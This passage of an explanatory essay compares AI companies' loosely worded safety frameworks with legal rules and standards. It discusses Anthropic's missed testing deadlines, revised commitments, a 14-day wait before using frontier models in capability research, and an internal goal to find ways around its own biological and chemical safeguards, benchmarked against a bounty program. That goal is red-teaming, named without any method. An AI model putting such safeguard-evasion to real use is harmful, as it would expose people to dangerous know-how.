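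Company safety frameworks have one advantage over the Pentagon's standard, which is that courts can judge the companies after something goes wrong. Kaplow expects a standard to acquire its content this way. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability if it failed to take reasonable care. "Reasonable care" is also vague, but judges and juries, who are independent of the company, have long applied it.

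### The case for loose wording

Anthropic tried stricter wording first. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found several breaches of the policy's wording. It had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with better ones without updating the text. More seriously, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though Anthropic judged that this posed little risk. The deadline had also pushed teams to test often when it would have been better to test thoroughly. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way of tracking compliance, and it extended the testing interval to six months.

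A critic could say that Anthropic missed its targets and then loosened them. That seems unfair for the late tests, since a three-day delay that improves a test does no harm. But Anthropic also replaced lists of required controls with "a strong argument" because it had found such lists "overly rigid", and then replaced the duty to pause with duties that depend on rivals. Each change had a sensible reason, but each made it harder for outsiders to show that the company had broken its word.

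Good rules are hard to write for AI safety. Anthropic adjusted its definition of automated research twice between February and July 2026, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Kaplow would expect this, because rules suit conduct that recurs, and each new generation of models can do things that earlier ones could not. A company that fixed its safeguards in detail in 2023 would have been defending against the wrong attacks by 2026. The Pentagon made the same argument for the word "appropriate", and it is about as persuasive for AI companies, perhaps more so, since AI models change faster than missiles.

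The argument justifies vague wording about which safeguards a company needs. It is a much weaker reason to leave open who judges them, when that person must decide, or what the public learns, because a company can settle those in advance however fast the technology moves. For instance, OpenAI could have promised, without predicting what Astra could do, that no Critical model would go on sale until an outside body had published its view of the safeguards.

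Both companies now say they want governments to take over some of this. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Amodei's proposals include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

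In the meantime, some of Anthropic's own goals come closer to rules. In February 2026 it set a goal that by January 1, 2027, it would find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as met in October, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic graded the result itself, but the goal had a date and a benchmark, so an embedded evaluator could check it.

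Anthropic's newest commitment is similar. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company still decides which models qualify. It calls the wait experimental, and two weeks may be too short to discover much. Like the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants before a weapon kills, 14 days is a crude number that anyone with access can verify.
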